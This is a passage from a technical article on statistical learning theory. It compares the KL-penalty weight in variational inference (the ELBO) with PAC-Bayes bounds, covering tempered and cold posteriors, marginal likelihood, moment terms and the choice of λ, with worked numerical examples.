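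Other bounds put the KL penalty under a square root. For a loss between 0 and 1, one such bound is the average training risk plus √((KL + c)/2n), where c collects the constants. Differentiating the square root with respect to the KL penalty shows that the minimiser is again a Gibbs posterior, but with λ = √(8n(KL + c)), where KL is evaluated at the solution. This posterior matches the one from Bayes' rule only by coincidence. For example, with n = 10,000 and KL + c = 50, λ is 2,000 and the temperature is 5.

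The condition on the family is easy to satisfy because the bound holds for every q, so restricting the search can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Alquier minimises Catoni's bound over Gaussians and notes that the result is a variational approximation of the Gibbs posterior. If one method searches only mean-field Gaussians and the other searches all distributions, their answers usually differ even at the same λ.

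### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight shows what λ does. The weight w is the unknown mean of some measurements, the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and ten observations with known variance 1 have an average of exactly 1. Up to a constant, the training risk is (w − 1)²/2. Multiplying the prior by exp(−λr(w)) gives

$$\rho_\lambda(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w - 1)^2\right),$$

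which is a Gaussian with mean λ/(1 + λ) and variance 1/(1 + λ). Since the minimiser is Gaussian, variational inference with a Gaussian q finds it exactly.

| λ | η | T | Mean of q | Variance of q | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √10 = 3.16 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 2.30 |

In this model, the data count as λ observations, and the prior counts as one more with value 0. At λ = √n, a common choice in PAC-Bayes theory, the ten measurements count as about three. At η = 10 they count as a hundred, and q has a standard deviation of 0.0995. The average of ten measurements has a standard deviation of 0.316 across samples, so this q is far too narrow if the model is right.

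### The same minimiser without the same guarantee

Under these conditions, the negative ELBO and the bound have the same minimisers but different values. At λ = n, the bound equals the negative ELBO per example plus (ln(1/δ) + Ψ)/n. Ψ is never negative, because the average of R(w) − r′(w) over datasets is zero and the exponential is convex. The negative ELBO per example is therefore always below the bound, and it is not itself an upper bound on the true risk.

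The moment term can be infinite. Suppose the measurements in the one-weight example really come from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. Averaging over datasets first, as Shalaeva and colleagues do for linear regression, leaves a prior average of exp(a(w − μ)²), where a = nη²/(2(1 + η)). A Gaussian prior with variance s² makes this average finite only if

$$s^2 < \frac{1 + \eta}{n\eta^2}.$$

With n = 10 and η = 1, the prior variance of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the bound is infinite, although the Bayesian posterior still minimises the part of the formula that depends on q. At λ = √n the limit is 1.32, so the moment term is finite, and it equals 2.50 if μ = 1. With δ = 0.05, the bound then exceeds the average training risk by (0.62 + 3.00 + 2.50)/3.16, or about 1.9. The theorem therefore gives a loose guarantee for the distribution that departs from Bayes' rule, but none for the Bayesian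 posterior.

A different theorem does provide a guarantee at λ = n without a moment term, but for a weaker quantity. Zhang's inequality, in its simplest case, follows from the same three steps with another choice of h. Let ℓ(w) be the loss of w on one new example, and take

$$h(w) = -n\,r(w) - n\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\ell(w)}\right].$$

For independent examples, the average of e^h over datasets is exactly 1 for every w, so the term that would have been Ψ is zero. For log loss, e^(−ℓ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Writing p̄(w) for the average of that probability over new examples, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every q,

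$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln \bar p(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound holds for unbounded log loss, and its right side is the negative ELBO per example plus ln(1/δ)/n. The left side is smaller than the true risk because it averages over examples before taking the logarithm. The gap is small for network A in the cat example, where the average probability p̄ is 0.65, so −ln p̄ is 0.431 and the true risk is 0.458. But a network that gives the correct answer probability 0.9 on 99% of examples and 10⁻¹⁰ on the rest has a true risk of 0.335 and a −ln p̄ of only 0.115. Rare, confident mistakes therefore barely affect the quantity that the ELBO guarantee bounds, although log loss penalises them most.

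In *Unifying Variational Inference and PAC-Bayes for Supervised Learning that Scales*, Thakur, Van Hoof and colleagues (2019) call the two approaches "algorithmically the same", which shows how easily the difference can be overlooked. They train neural networks to imitate expert controllers in six simulated locomotion tasks. Their bound replaces the moment term with s²/2, where the variance factor s² describes how widely the loss varies. Nobody knows s² for a neural network, and they set it to 100 by hand.

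During training, the ELBO and the paper's bound had a correlation of 1 in all six tasks. This follows from the algebra, since the two differ only by constants, so it is not evidence that the bound is valid. The paper also reports that the bounds held on validation data. That shows the chosen value was large enough in those tests, but a risk certificate requires a value known to be large enough for the data distribution.

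### Learning the prior from the data

Many practitioners also set the prior's variance by maximising the ELBO over it and q together. This breaks the agreement between the ELBO and the PAC-Bayes bound in two ways, one of which is easy to fix.

The theorem requires a prior fixed in advance. Germain and colleagues relax this requirement by fixing a list of L priors and applying the bound to each with δ/L in place of δ. All L bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so one may choose a prior from the list after seeing the data. This adds ln L to the KL penalty. With 1,000 candidate priors and λ = 50,000, the bound increases by 0.00014.

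The other problem is that the moment term is an average over the prior, so it is constant when only q varies but changes when the prior does. Maximising the ELBO over the prior does not account for this change. In the formula that Shalaeva and colleagues derive for linear regression, the term averages a function that grows rapidly with the distance between weights drawn from the prior and the true weights. A wide prior lowers the KL penalty for a q far from zero, but it also gives more probability to weights far from the true ones, for which the training risk can fall far below the true risk.

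In the one-weight example with λ = n, the ELBO is highest at a prior variance of 0.9, where the moment term is infinite. At λ = √n, the corresponding objective is best at a prior variance of 0.68. If the true mean is 1, the full bound, including the moment term, is lowest at a prior variance near 0.21.

Germain and colleagues prove that choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood is the same as choosing the one with the lowest bound, but their result uses the same constants for the moment term in every model. Sharing constants is reasonable for a few models whose losses vary about equally, but it can't justify learning a prior's width, because a wider prior makes the loss vary more.

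### Tempered and cold posteriors

Changing λ tempers the posterior. Many papers on neural networks instead report results for cold posteriors, in which the temperature also applies to the prior:

$$p_{\text{tempered}}(w) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w), \qquad p_{\text{cold}}(w) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\right]^{1/T}.$$

The objectives differ as well. The KL penalty is the sum of two parts, E_q[ln q(w)] and −E_q[ln p(w)]. The tempered posterior minimises

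$$n\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + T\left(\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(w)]\right),$$

while expanding the divergence from q to the cold posterior and multiplying by T gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + T\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(w)].$$

In the cold version, T multiplies only the term that rewards a spread-out q, not the term that favours weights likely under the prior. The cold posterior is the Bayesian posterior raised to a power, which does not move its peak. As T falls towards zero, the cold posterior therefore concentrates on the most probable weights under the Bayesian posterior, while the tempered posterior concentrates on the weights that fit the data best, because the prior has less and less influence.

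Aitchison (2020) explains in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* why both versions are in use. Researchers who sample with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, usually scale the whole log-posterior. Those who use variational inference scale the KL penalty, which is called tempering.

With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance s², a cold posterior equals the tempered posterior at the same T with a narrower prior of variance Ts². Dividing the prior's log-density term −w²/(2s²) by T gives −w²/(2Ts²), which is the corresponding term for a Gaussian with variance Ts².

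In the one-weight example at T = 0.1, tempering with the original prior gives mean 0.990 and variance 0.0099. Cooling gives mean 0.909 and variance 0.0091, the same as tempering with a prior of variance 0.1. Cooling keeps the mean of the Bayesian posterior and reduces the variance to one tenth. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) describes the same behaviour for Bayesian linear regression in general, where cooling keeps the mean and multiplies the covariance by T. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) extends this to the mean-field approximation.

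Pitas and Arbel, following Aitchison, treat cooling and tempering as equivalent for Gaussian priors. This is true if the prior variance can change with T, but not if an experiment fixes the prior variance and varies only T. Two such experiments can give different best temperatures because one tempered and the other cooled. A uniform prior on a box stays the same when raised to a power and normalised, so cooling and tempering coincide for it without any change to its parameters.

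The PAC-Bayes theorem also covers a cold posterior. If the original prior is Gaussian with variance s², the cold posterior at temperature T is the Gibbs posterior for λ = n/T and a prior of variance Ts². The bound holds if T and s² are fixed before the data are seen, and the KL penalty and the moment term must then use the narrower prior.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, point out that in regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², tempering the likelihood gives the exact posterior of a model with noise variance Tσ². In classification, tempering does not amount to a change of noise level. At T = 1/2, it squares the class probabilities, so a network that gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.81 or 0.01. These do not add up to 1, so they are not the label probabilities of any model.

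## The view that the weight should be one

On the orthodox Bayesian view, the weight of the KL penalty cannot be tuned. If the likelihood is literally the probability of the data given the model's weights, and the prior is literally the probability of those weights, then together they determine a joint probability of weights and data. The posterior is the conditional probability of the weights given the observed data. The definition of conditional probability contains no adjustable constant, so η = T = 1.

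In the cat example, suppose a fair coin picks network A or B in each of 1,000 repetitions, and the chosen network samples labels for the two photographs from its own probabilities. About 500 repetitions use A, and 360 of those produce the labels in the training set, as do 90 of the 500 that use B. A therefore generated the labels in 360 of the 450 matching repetitions, or 80%, which is the Bayesian posterior. Someone who set η = 2 would put this probability at 94%. They would pay up to 94 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A generated the labels, although the ticket is worth 80 cents.

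The same assumptions make the Bayesian posterior the best basis for prediction. If the true weights are drawn from the prior, averaging the networks' predictions over the posterior gives the lowest expected log loss on the next example of any use of the training data. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to John Aitchison's work in 1975. This optimality is no longer guaranteed when the model is misspecified, which is why some authors give the data less weight.

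### What the objective measures at other weights

At T = 1, the largest possible ELBO is ln p(D), so training also yields an estimate of the log evidence, and people use it to compare architectures or prior widths. At other temperatures the maximum is different:

$$\max_q \left\{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D \mid w)] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)\right\} = T \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\!\left[p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\right].$$

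In the cat example, the log evidence ln p(D) is −0.799. At T = 1/2, the maximum of the objective is −0.645, which exceeds the log evidence, so the cold objective is not a lower bound. At T = 2, the maximum is −0.904, and the warm objective is still a lower bound, but a looser one.

The expectation on the right is a tempered evidence, not a probability of the data. Two photographs have four possible pairs of labels, and p(D) sums to 1 over these pairs. At T = 1/2 the tempered evidence sums to only 0.43. The sum also depends on the model, and would be 0.56 for network A alone and 0.30 for network B alone. Ranking models by tempered evidence at a cold temperature therefore favours models with confident predictions before anyone looks at the labels.

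### Occam's razor and the marginal likelihood

The evidence penalises complexity without any extra term because it adds up to 1 over all possible datasets, so a model that could have produced many different datasets must give each a low probability. *It's all in your head*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning arguments, traces this explanation to David MacKay's work on neural networks in the early 1990s. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with data on a straight line. A polynomial of degree 100 can fit the line as well as a linear function, but its prior spreads over so many other curves that its evidence is far lower.

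When the posterior has a single narrow peak at ŵ, the evidence is roughly

$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat{w}) \times \frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}}.$$

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. In the one-weight example with ten measurements, it is 0.032 for a prior with standard deviation 10 and 0.0032 for a prior with standard deviation 100. The KL penalty in the ELBO has the same effect, since it grows as q becomes narrower than the prior. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes, 2026) credits this reading of the ELBO to Hinton and van Camp among others, and proves for linear regression that a restricted q can distort it.

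Germain and colleagues repeated a textbook demonstration of the effect. They drew 15 noisy points from a sine curve and fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The KL penalty rose with every degree, while the average training loss dropped sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and changed little after that. The evidence was highest at degree 3, and the loss on 1,000 fresh points tended to rise beyond degree 4.

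### The cost of encoding the weights

Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper treated the KL penalty as part of the length of a message. A sender and a receiver both have the photographs and the prior, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

1. The sender trains q and draws weights from it, using a string of random bits to make the draw.
2. The sender transmits the weights in a code based on the prior, which costs −log₂ p(w) bits.
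3. The sender transmits the labels in a code based on the network's probabilities, which costs −log₂ p(D | w) bits.
4. The receiver now has the labels, so they can repeat the training, obtain the same q and work out which random bits led to those weights. This recovers −log₂ q(w) bits, which could have carried some other message.

On average, sending the weights takes a net number of bits equal to the KL divergence from the prior to q. For continuous weights the sender must also choose a rounding precision, but the bits this adds appear in steps 2 and 4 with opposite signs and cancel. In the cat example, naming a network takes 1 bit and the receiver recovers 0.722, so the weights take a net 0.278 bits. The labels take another 0.874, for a total of 1.152 bits, which equals −log₂ 0.45. Sending the two labels without a network would take 2 bits.

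On this reading the weight is one because a bit used to describe the network adds as much to the message as a bit used to describe the labels. Setting T = 1/2 counts each bit for the network as half a bit, which no actual code does. However, the argument is about the shortest message for the training labels, and someone who wants accurate predictions on new photographs may not care how long that message is.

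### Coherence allows any fixed weight

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether one analyses all the data at once or in stages, using each posterior as the next prior, but this property doesn't single out η = 1. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, update a prior with a loss function instead of a likelihood, multiplying the prior by exp(−η × loss) and rescaling. Because exponents add, the order and grouping of the data make no difference for any fixed η. In the cat example with η = 2, the first photograph moves the odds on A to 2.25 to 1 and the second multiplies them by 7.11, which gives the same 16 to 1 as a single update on both.

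A weight that changes with the sample size breaks coherence. With λ = √n, η is 1 for one example and 0.71 for two. The posterior after one example gives that example full weight, so it cannot serve as the prior for the two-example analysis, which weights it at 0.71. Fixing η in advance for a planned sample size avoids the problem.

Coherence therefore doesn't determine the weight, so something else has to. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, a 2018 paper on this kind of updating, requires a person who updates with a loss to calibrate the loss's weight against the prior and to be willing to post odds based on the result. The ticket in the cat example is a bet of this kind, but it has a known fair price only because the example specifies how the labels arise.

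*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes belief posteriors, which are conditional probabilities, from decision posteriors, which are the best way to randomise among options given a loss and a penalty. Its main theorem is that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. A Gibbs posterior built from some other loss can still be coherent, but only as a decision rule.

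### Absorbing the weight into the model

Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that in regression with Gaussian noise, tempering only changes the model's noise variance from σ² to Tσ². The orthodox argument therefore rules out T = 0.1 only for someone who is sure of the noise variance.

The noise variance also enters the predictions, though. In the one-weight example at T = 0.1, the variance of q is 0.0099, so the predictive variance for the next measurement is about 0.11 if the model's noise variance is 0.1 and about 1.01 if it is 1. Someone who trains at T = 0.1 and then predicts with noise variance 1 is using different noise levels to learn and to predict, which no single model does.

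The absorbed version also gives a way to choose T from the data. The total log loss plus T times the KL penalty can't be used to choose T, because the KL penalty is never negative and the smallest T therefore always minimizes the sum. The negative log-likelihood of the model with noise variance Tσ² contains the squared-error term divided by T and an additional term, (n/2) ln T, so the model's evidence falls if T is too large or too small.

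Something similar works for the error rate of a two-class classifier. Germain and colleagues credit the idea to a 2015 thesis by Lacoste. Suppose each observed label is the classifier's answer, flipped with probability ε. The likelihood of k errors in n examples is ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k), which is proportional to exp(−ηk) with

$$\eta = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

A weight of 1 per error corresponds to a flip rate of 27%, and a weight of 2.2 to a flip rate of 10%. Every positive weight is the standard Bayesian choice for some flip rate below one half.

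Log loss for a softmax classifier, which turns a network's outputs into class probabilities, behaves differently because the tempered probabilities no longer add up to 1. At T = 1/2 they sum to 0.82 for a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.5 for one that gives each class 0.5. Dividing by the sum restores a proper model with sharper probabilities, 0.988 and 0.012 in the first case. But the sum depends on the weights, so dividing by it changes the posterior. The tempered likelihood equals the sharper model's likelihood times this sum, which is up to twice as large for confident networks on each example, whichever label is correct, and no choice of noise level removes this factor.

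### The marginal likelihood as a guide to new data

The link that Germain and colleagues found between the evidence and the true risk has a compact form for bounded log loss. If the loss always lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average true risk under the Bayesian posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}[R(w)] \le a + \frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\left[1 - e^{a}\,\big(p(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/n}\right].$$

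The right side of the bound falls as the evidence p(D) rises, which is the reason for the paper's result on model selection. A related result favours averaging over models instead of picking one, because the bound then depends on the sum of the models' evidences instead of the largest.

Later papers rely on this connection. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the marginal likelihood as corresponding directly to a PAC-Bayes bound. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) concludes that approximating the negative log evidence controls an upper bound on the true risk. But the bound it quotes divides the KL penalty by √n, and with plain log loss the minimum of that bound is a tempered evidence at η = 1/√n.

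An upper bound can also be too loose to rank models. With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 4, δ = 0.05 and a negative log evidence of 0.30 per example, the bound is 1.06. The true risk could be anywhere below that, so a model with a higher bound may well have the lower risk.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas model selection needs a measure of generalisation, which depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. In the one-weight example, wide priors with standard deviations of 10 and 100 lead to almost identical posteriors, with means of 0.999 and 1.000 and a variance of 0.100. Their predictions are therefore almost identical, but their evidences differ by a factor of ten.

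Their clearest experiment uses sums of sines and cosines, for which the evidence has an exact formula. They generated 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine against a model with only three, using a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but the log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, a ratio of about 65 billion to one in favour of the smaller model. The larger model predicted better with more than 50 points, but the evidence was higher for the smaller one until there were 297 points.

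This happened largely because of the prior. The true coefficients shrank quickly with frequency, and when Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that shrank in the same way, it had the best evidence and also predicted well. An orthodox Bayesian can therefore say that the evidence correctly rejected a bad prior. Lotfi and colleagues reply that people selecting a model usually don't know which prior is good. Either way, the experiment counts against using the value of the ELBO to choose between priors, but not against η = 1 within a given model.

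They also tested 25 image classifiers, replacing the exact posterior with a Gaussian approximation around one solution. The evidence correlated positively with test accuracy under a narrow prior and negatively under a wide one, although the prior's width barely changed the accuracy. For related estimates, they multiplied the approximate posterior's covariance by a factor between 0.1 and 0.001 to keep accuracy from collapsing, which for a Gaussian amounts to using a cold posterior.

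Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which conditions on part of the training data and scores only the predictions for the rest. Fong and Holmes had already shown why the early predictions matter. Their paper, *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proves that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every size of held-out set. In the cat example, predicting each label from the other gives an average loss of 0.356 and predicting both from the prior gives 0.443, which add up to 0.799, the negative log evidence. With 50,000 examples, predictions made after seeing ten examples count as much toward the log evidence as those made after seeing 49,990.

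*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites the PAC-Bayes guarantees in response to this criticism and calls the debate "far from concluded". Its claim that choosing a model by its evidence guarantees good performance on new data is too strong, because the bound must also be small and the candidate models fixed in advance.

The most detailed reply is ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*. It recommends cross-validation for a model that will not learn after deployment, and the marginal likelihood or conditional marginal likelihood for one that keeps learning from each example. It also points out that the code for one panel of the image-classifier results computed an ordinary validation loss instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the panel and replied that its conclusion still held and that most of their experiments were exact. Even after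 the correction, the validation loss of the averaged predictions tracked test accuracy better than the conditional marginal likelihood did.

The post also reports a linear regression test with 64 features and up to 500 training examples, in which the evidence failed to identify the best of three models. The conditional evidence, with half the data held back, identified it only once four fifths of the data was available.

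The evidence does better when the model stays the same and the dataset changes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, discusses a PAC-Bayes bound based on the evidence of the functions a network computes, using an infinitely wide network in place of the real one. The bound rises as more training labels are corrupted, and it ranks three standard image datasets in their usual order of difficulty.

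## The view that the weight is a parameter of the bound

The orthodox argument derives the KL weight from a joint probability of model weights and data, which PAC-Bayes theorems do not contain. The general bound, proved earlier with the change-of-measure inequality, holds for any λ > 0 fixed before the data arrive, and no value is more correct than another. Theorists therefore treat λ as a free constant and look for the value that makes the bound lowest.

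Write K for KL(q ∥ p) + ln(1/δ). The bound exceeds the average training risk by

$$\text{gap}(\lambda) = \frac{K}{\lambda} + \frac{\Psi(\lambda, n)}{\lambda}.$$

The KL contribution K/λ falls as λ grows, while the moment contribution Ψ/λ rises. The best λ balances them, so it depends on how tightly one can bound the moment term.

### The moment term for a bounded loss

For a fixed network w and n independent examples, exp(λ(R(w) − r(w))) is a product of n independent factors of the form e^{tU}, where t = λ/n and U is the true risk minus the loss on one example. If the loss lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of each factor.

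1. Let g(t) = ln E[e^{tU}]. Then g(0) = 0, and the slope of g at zero is the mean of U, which is also zero.
2. The second derivative g″(t) is the variance of U after reweighting its distribution by e^{tU}. Reweighting can't move U outside its interval of width C, and a variable on such an interval has variance at most C²/4, the value for a fair coin that pays 0 or C.
3. Integrating twice gives g(t) ≤ t²C²/8.

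The product of the n factors at t = λ/n is at most exp(λ²C²/(8n)). This bound is the same for every w, so it still holds after averaging over the prior, and the moment term Ψ/λ is at most λC²/(8n).

Germain and colleagues give a value four times as large, λ(b − a)²/(2n) for a loss between a and b. They note that U lies between −(b − a) and b − a, so they apply the lemma with a width of 2(b − a). But for a fixed network the true risk is constant, so U varies only as much as the loss does, over a width of b − a. Shalaeva and colleagues, including Germain, give the factor as 1/8.

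### λ = n against λ = √n

With the tighter constant, two common choices of λ give

$$\text{gap}(n) \le \frac{K}{n} + \frac{C^2}{8}, \qquad \text{gap}(\sqrt{n}) \le \frac{K}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{C^2}{8\sqrt{n}}.$$

At λ = n, the term C²/8 remains no matter how much data there is. For an error rate, where C = 1, the bound would never fall below 12.5%, even for a classifier with no training errors. With the factor of 1/2 that Germain and colleagues give in place of 1/8, the limit would be 50%. At λ = √n, the gap shrinks to zero as long as K grows more slowly than √n.

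The floor at λ = n comes from the bound and need not affect the posterior. In the one-weight example, Bayes' rule uses λ = n at every sample size, and its posterior still converges to the true mean as the number of measurements grows.

A fixed temperature can leave a floor in more specialised bounds too. Zhu and colleagues study binary classification with noisy labels and compare the learner with a reference predictor whose error rate is L. For T up to 1, they guarantee a limiting error of at most 1 − 2^{−H(L)/T}, where H is the binary entropy in bits. If L is 10%, the bound is 27.8% at T = 1. Their formula for higher temperatures gives 16.6% at T = 2, and the bound approaches 10% only as T grows without limit.

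### The best λ and the square-root bound

For a bounded loss, the gap is at most K/λ + λC²/(8n). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sqrt{8nK}}{C}, \qquad T^* = C\sqrt{\frac{n}{8K}}, \qquad \text{gap}(\lambda^*) \le C\sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}}.$$

The two contributions are equal at λ*. If K stays fixed, T* grows like √n, so a hundred times as much data makes the best temperature ten times higher. Under Bayes' rule, T = 1 at every sample size.

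Alquier gives a small example with 100 classifiers, a uniform prior and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier has an error rate of 26%. With δ = 0.05, K is ln(100/0.05) = 7.6 and the gap is 0.062, so the certificate is 32.2%. The best λ is 247, which is a temperature of about 4. (The tutorial prints the logarithm in the denominator of λ*, but the certificate it goes on to state requires it in the numerator.)

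The square-root bounds described earlier, such as David McAllester's early bound for error rates, have no λ, but they contain the same trade-off with λ already optimised, since C√(K/(2n)) is the minimum of K/λ + λC²/(8n) over λ. Minimising such a bound over q therefore leads to the Gibbs posterior at λ*, where λ* is computed from K at the solution. One can train at some λ, compute K, use it to reset λ, and repeat. Alquier warns that optimising λ and q together is tricky, and points to a later bound designed to make it easier.

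This implied weight equals the ELBO's when K = nC²/8. For C = 1 and 60,000 examples, K is n/8 = 7,500 nats and the gap is 25 percentage points. In general, T* = C²/(4 × gap), so the best temperature for an error-rate bound is cold only when the gap is above 25 points. For a loss with a range of 4 or more, λ = n is the best choice only when the gap is at least as large as the maximum possible loss.

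Alquier also describes a network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, trained on 10,000 images. A uniform prior over all such networks makes K about 693,000. The formulas then give a very cold temperature of 0.04 and a gap of 5.9, although the error rate can't exceed 1.

### Clipped log loss on 60,000 images

Log loss is unbounded, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. The simplest fix is clipping, which raises every probability below some threshold to that threshold. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ caps the loss at C = 11.5. Clipped probabilities can add up to slightly more than 1. Mixing a 0.01% share of the uniform distribution over ten classes into the predicted probabilities gives the same floor, keeps their sum at 1, and raises the loss on any example by at most about 0.0001.

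Suppose there are 60,000 training images in ten classes, K = 1,000, and the average training loss under q is 0.05. For simplicity, suppose also that K and the training loss are the same at every λ.

| λ | T | KL contribution | Moment contribution | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n = 245 | 245 | 4.08 | 0.07 | 4.20 |
| 1,903 | 31.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 9,900 | 6.1 | 0.10 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
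| n = 60,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 16.57 | 16.63 |

At λ = n, the moment contribution alone exceeds the largest possible loss. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3 nats. The best choice, λ = 1,903, leaves a gap of 1.05 nats and corresponds to a temperature far above 1. The usual theoretical choice, √n, is too small here because K is much larger than 1.

The best temperature is proportional to C, and C depends on the clipping threshold. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a temperature of 63 and a gap of 2.10, while a threshold of 10⁻² gives a temperature of 12.6 and a gap of 0.42. For a network that rarely assigns tiny probabilities to correct answers, changing the threshold would barely affect the training and test losses. The recommended weight therefore depends heavily on how one scores rare, extreme mistakes.

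### Tighter bounds and lower temperatures

Hoeffding's lemma allows for the worst case, a loss that is 0 half the time and C half the time, which has variance C²/4. A trained network is far from this case: if its average loss is 0.3 and the only possible losses are 0 and C = 11.5, the loss is 11.5 on fewer than 3% of examples, and its variance is about a tenth of C²/4.

Catoni's exponential form, whose parameter β corresponds to λ = βn/C, accounts for this. With the same numbers, its bound is 4.19 at λ = √n, 0.68 at λ = 1,903, 0.33 at λ = 9,900 and 0.74 at λ = n. The bound is lowest near λ = 9,900, a temperature of 6. At λ = n, two valid theorems thus give certificates of 0.74 and 16.63 for the same q and data.

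When λ = n, the exponential form still has a floor. With unlimited data and a training loss of 0.05, it would converge to 0.56, which is far lower than C²/8 but still eleven times the training loss.

Another approach uses the data to estimate how widely the loss varies. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets as an exercise a bound whose moment contribution is proportional to the average squared training loss. On the scale of the clipped loss, it is

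$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \le \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat V] + \frac{K}{\eta n}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{2C},$$

where V̂ is the average squared loss of a network on the training data and η = λ/n. If the average squared loss is 0.2, the best allowed η is the limit itself, 0.043. The gap is then 0.39 instead of 1.05, and the temperature is 23. Because V̂ changes with q, minimising this bound also penalises squared losses, and the result is no longer the shared objective.

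For one network and one value of K, the best temperatures under the three bounds are 31, 6 and 23. All three are warm, but the largest is about five times the smallest because the bounds control the moment term differently. Alquier cautions that a λ chosen by minimising a loose bound will probably not perform well in practice.

### Choosing λ after seeing the data

The formula for λ* contains K, which includes the KL penalty of a q that training chose from the data, but the theorem requires λ to be fixed before the data are seen. For each λ, the bound fails on a set of datasets with total probability at most δ, and this set can differ from one λ to the next. Someone who computes the bound at 1,000 values of λ and reports the lowest could be wrong whenever the dataset is in any of the 1,000 sets. At δ = 0.05, the failure probabilities can add up to 50, so a union bound guarantees nothing.

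The standard solution works like the earlier one for a list of priors. One fixes a finite grid of L values in advance and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(L/δ), and the bound then holds for every q and every λ in the grid simultaneously. This costs little because L appears only inside a logarithm. In the example with 60,000 images:

- A grid of all integers from 1 to n adds 11.0 to K and raises the gap from 1.051 to 1.057.
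- A grid of the powers of e from 1 to n has 12 values and adds only 2.5 to K. But 1,903 falls between two grid values, 1,097 and 2,981. The better of them is 2,981, which gives a gap of 1.16.
- A grid in which each value is 10% larger than the previous one has 116 values, and the gap is at most 1.055.

Alquier notes that, for large n, optimising λ over a geometric grid gives a tighter bound than McAllester's, since it adds a term of order ln ln n instead of ln n. McAllester's bound has smaller constants and can be better for small samples. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) similarly divides the possible outcomes into a finite number of events, optimises λ separately within each, and applies a union bound over the events. The resulting bound has λ already optimised, with an extra term of order ln n or ln ln n.

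Another option is to guess K in advance. For a model with d weights, a Gaussian prior and a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, Alquier replaces the KL penalty with an estimate of about (d/2) ln n plus a term for the size of the weights, and computes λ from that. With C = 1 and 60,000 examples, and ignoring the size term, the temperature is 1.17 for a model with 1,000 weights. It equals 1, the ELBO's value, for a model with about 1,360 weights.

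The λ in the certificate can differ from the λ used for training. Since the bound holds for every q, one can train with the ELBO at λ = n and then evaluate the bound at λ = 1,903. If that q has K = 1,000 and a training loss of 0.05, its certificate is 1.10, compared with 16.63 at λ = n. The floor of C²/8 is therefore not a reason to avoid training at T = 1. The bound supports using a warmer objective only because minimising it directly may find a q with a lower certificate.

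Some theorems exclude λ = n. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, prove a bound for data in which each input depends on the previous one. It requires λ below n/10, which means a temperature above 10. The KL contribution is divided by a number that measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past fades, so slowly changing data give a looser bound. As with independent data, λ can be tuned over a finite grid with a correction to the bound.

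### Log loss without a ceiling

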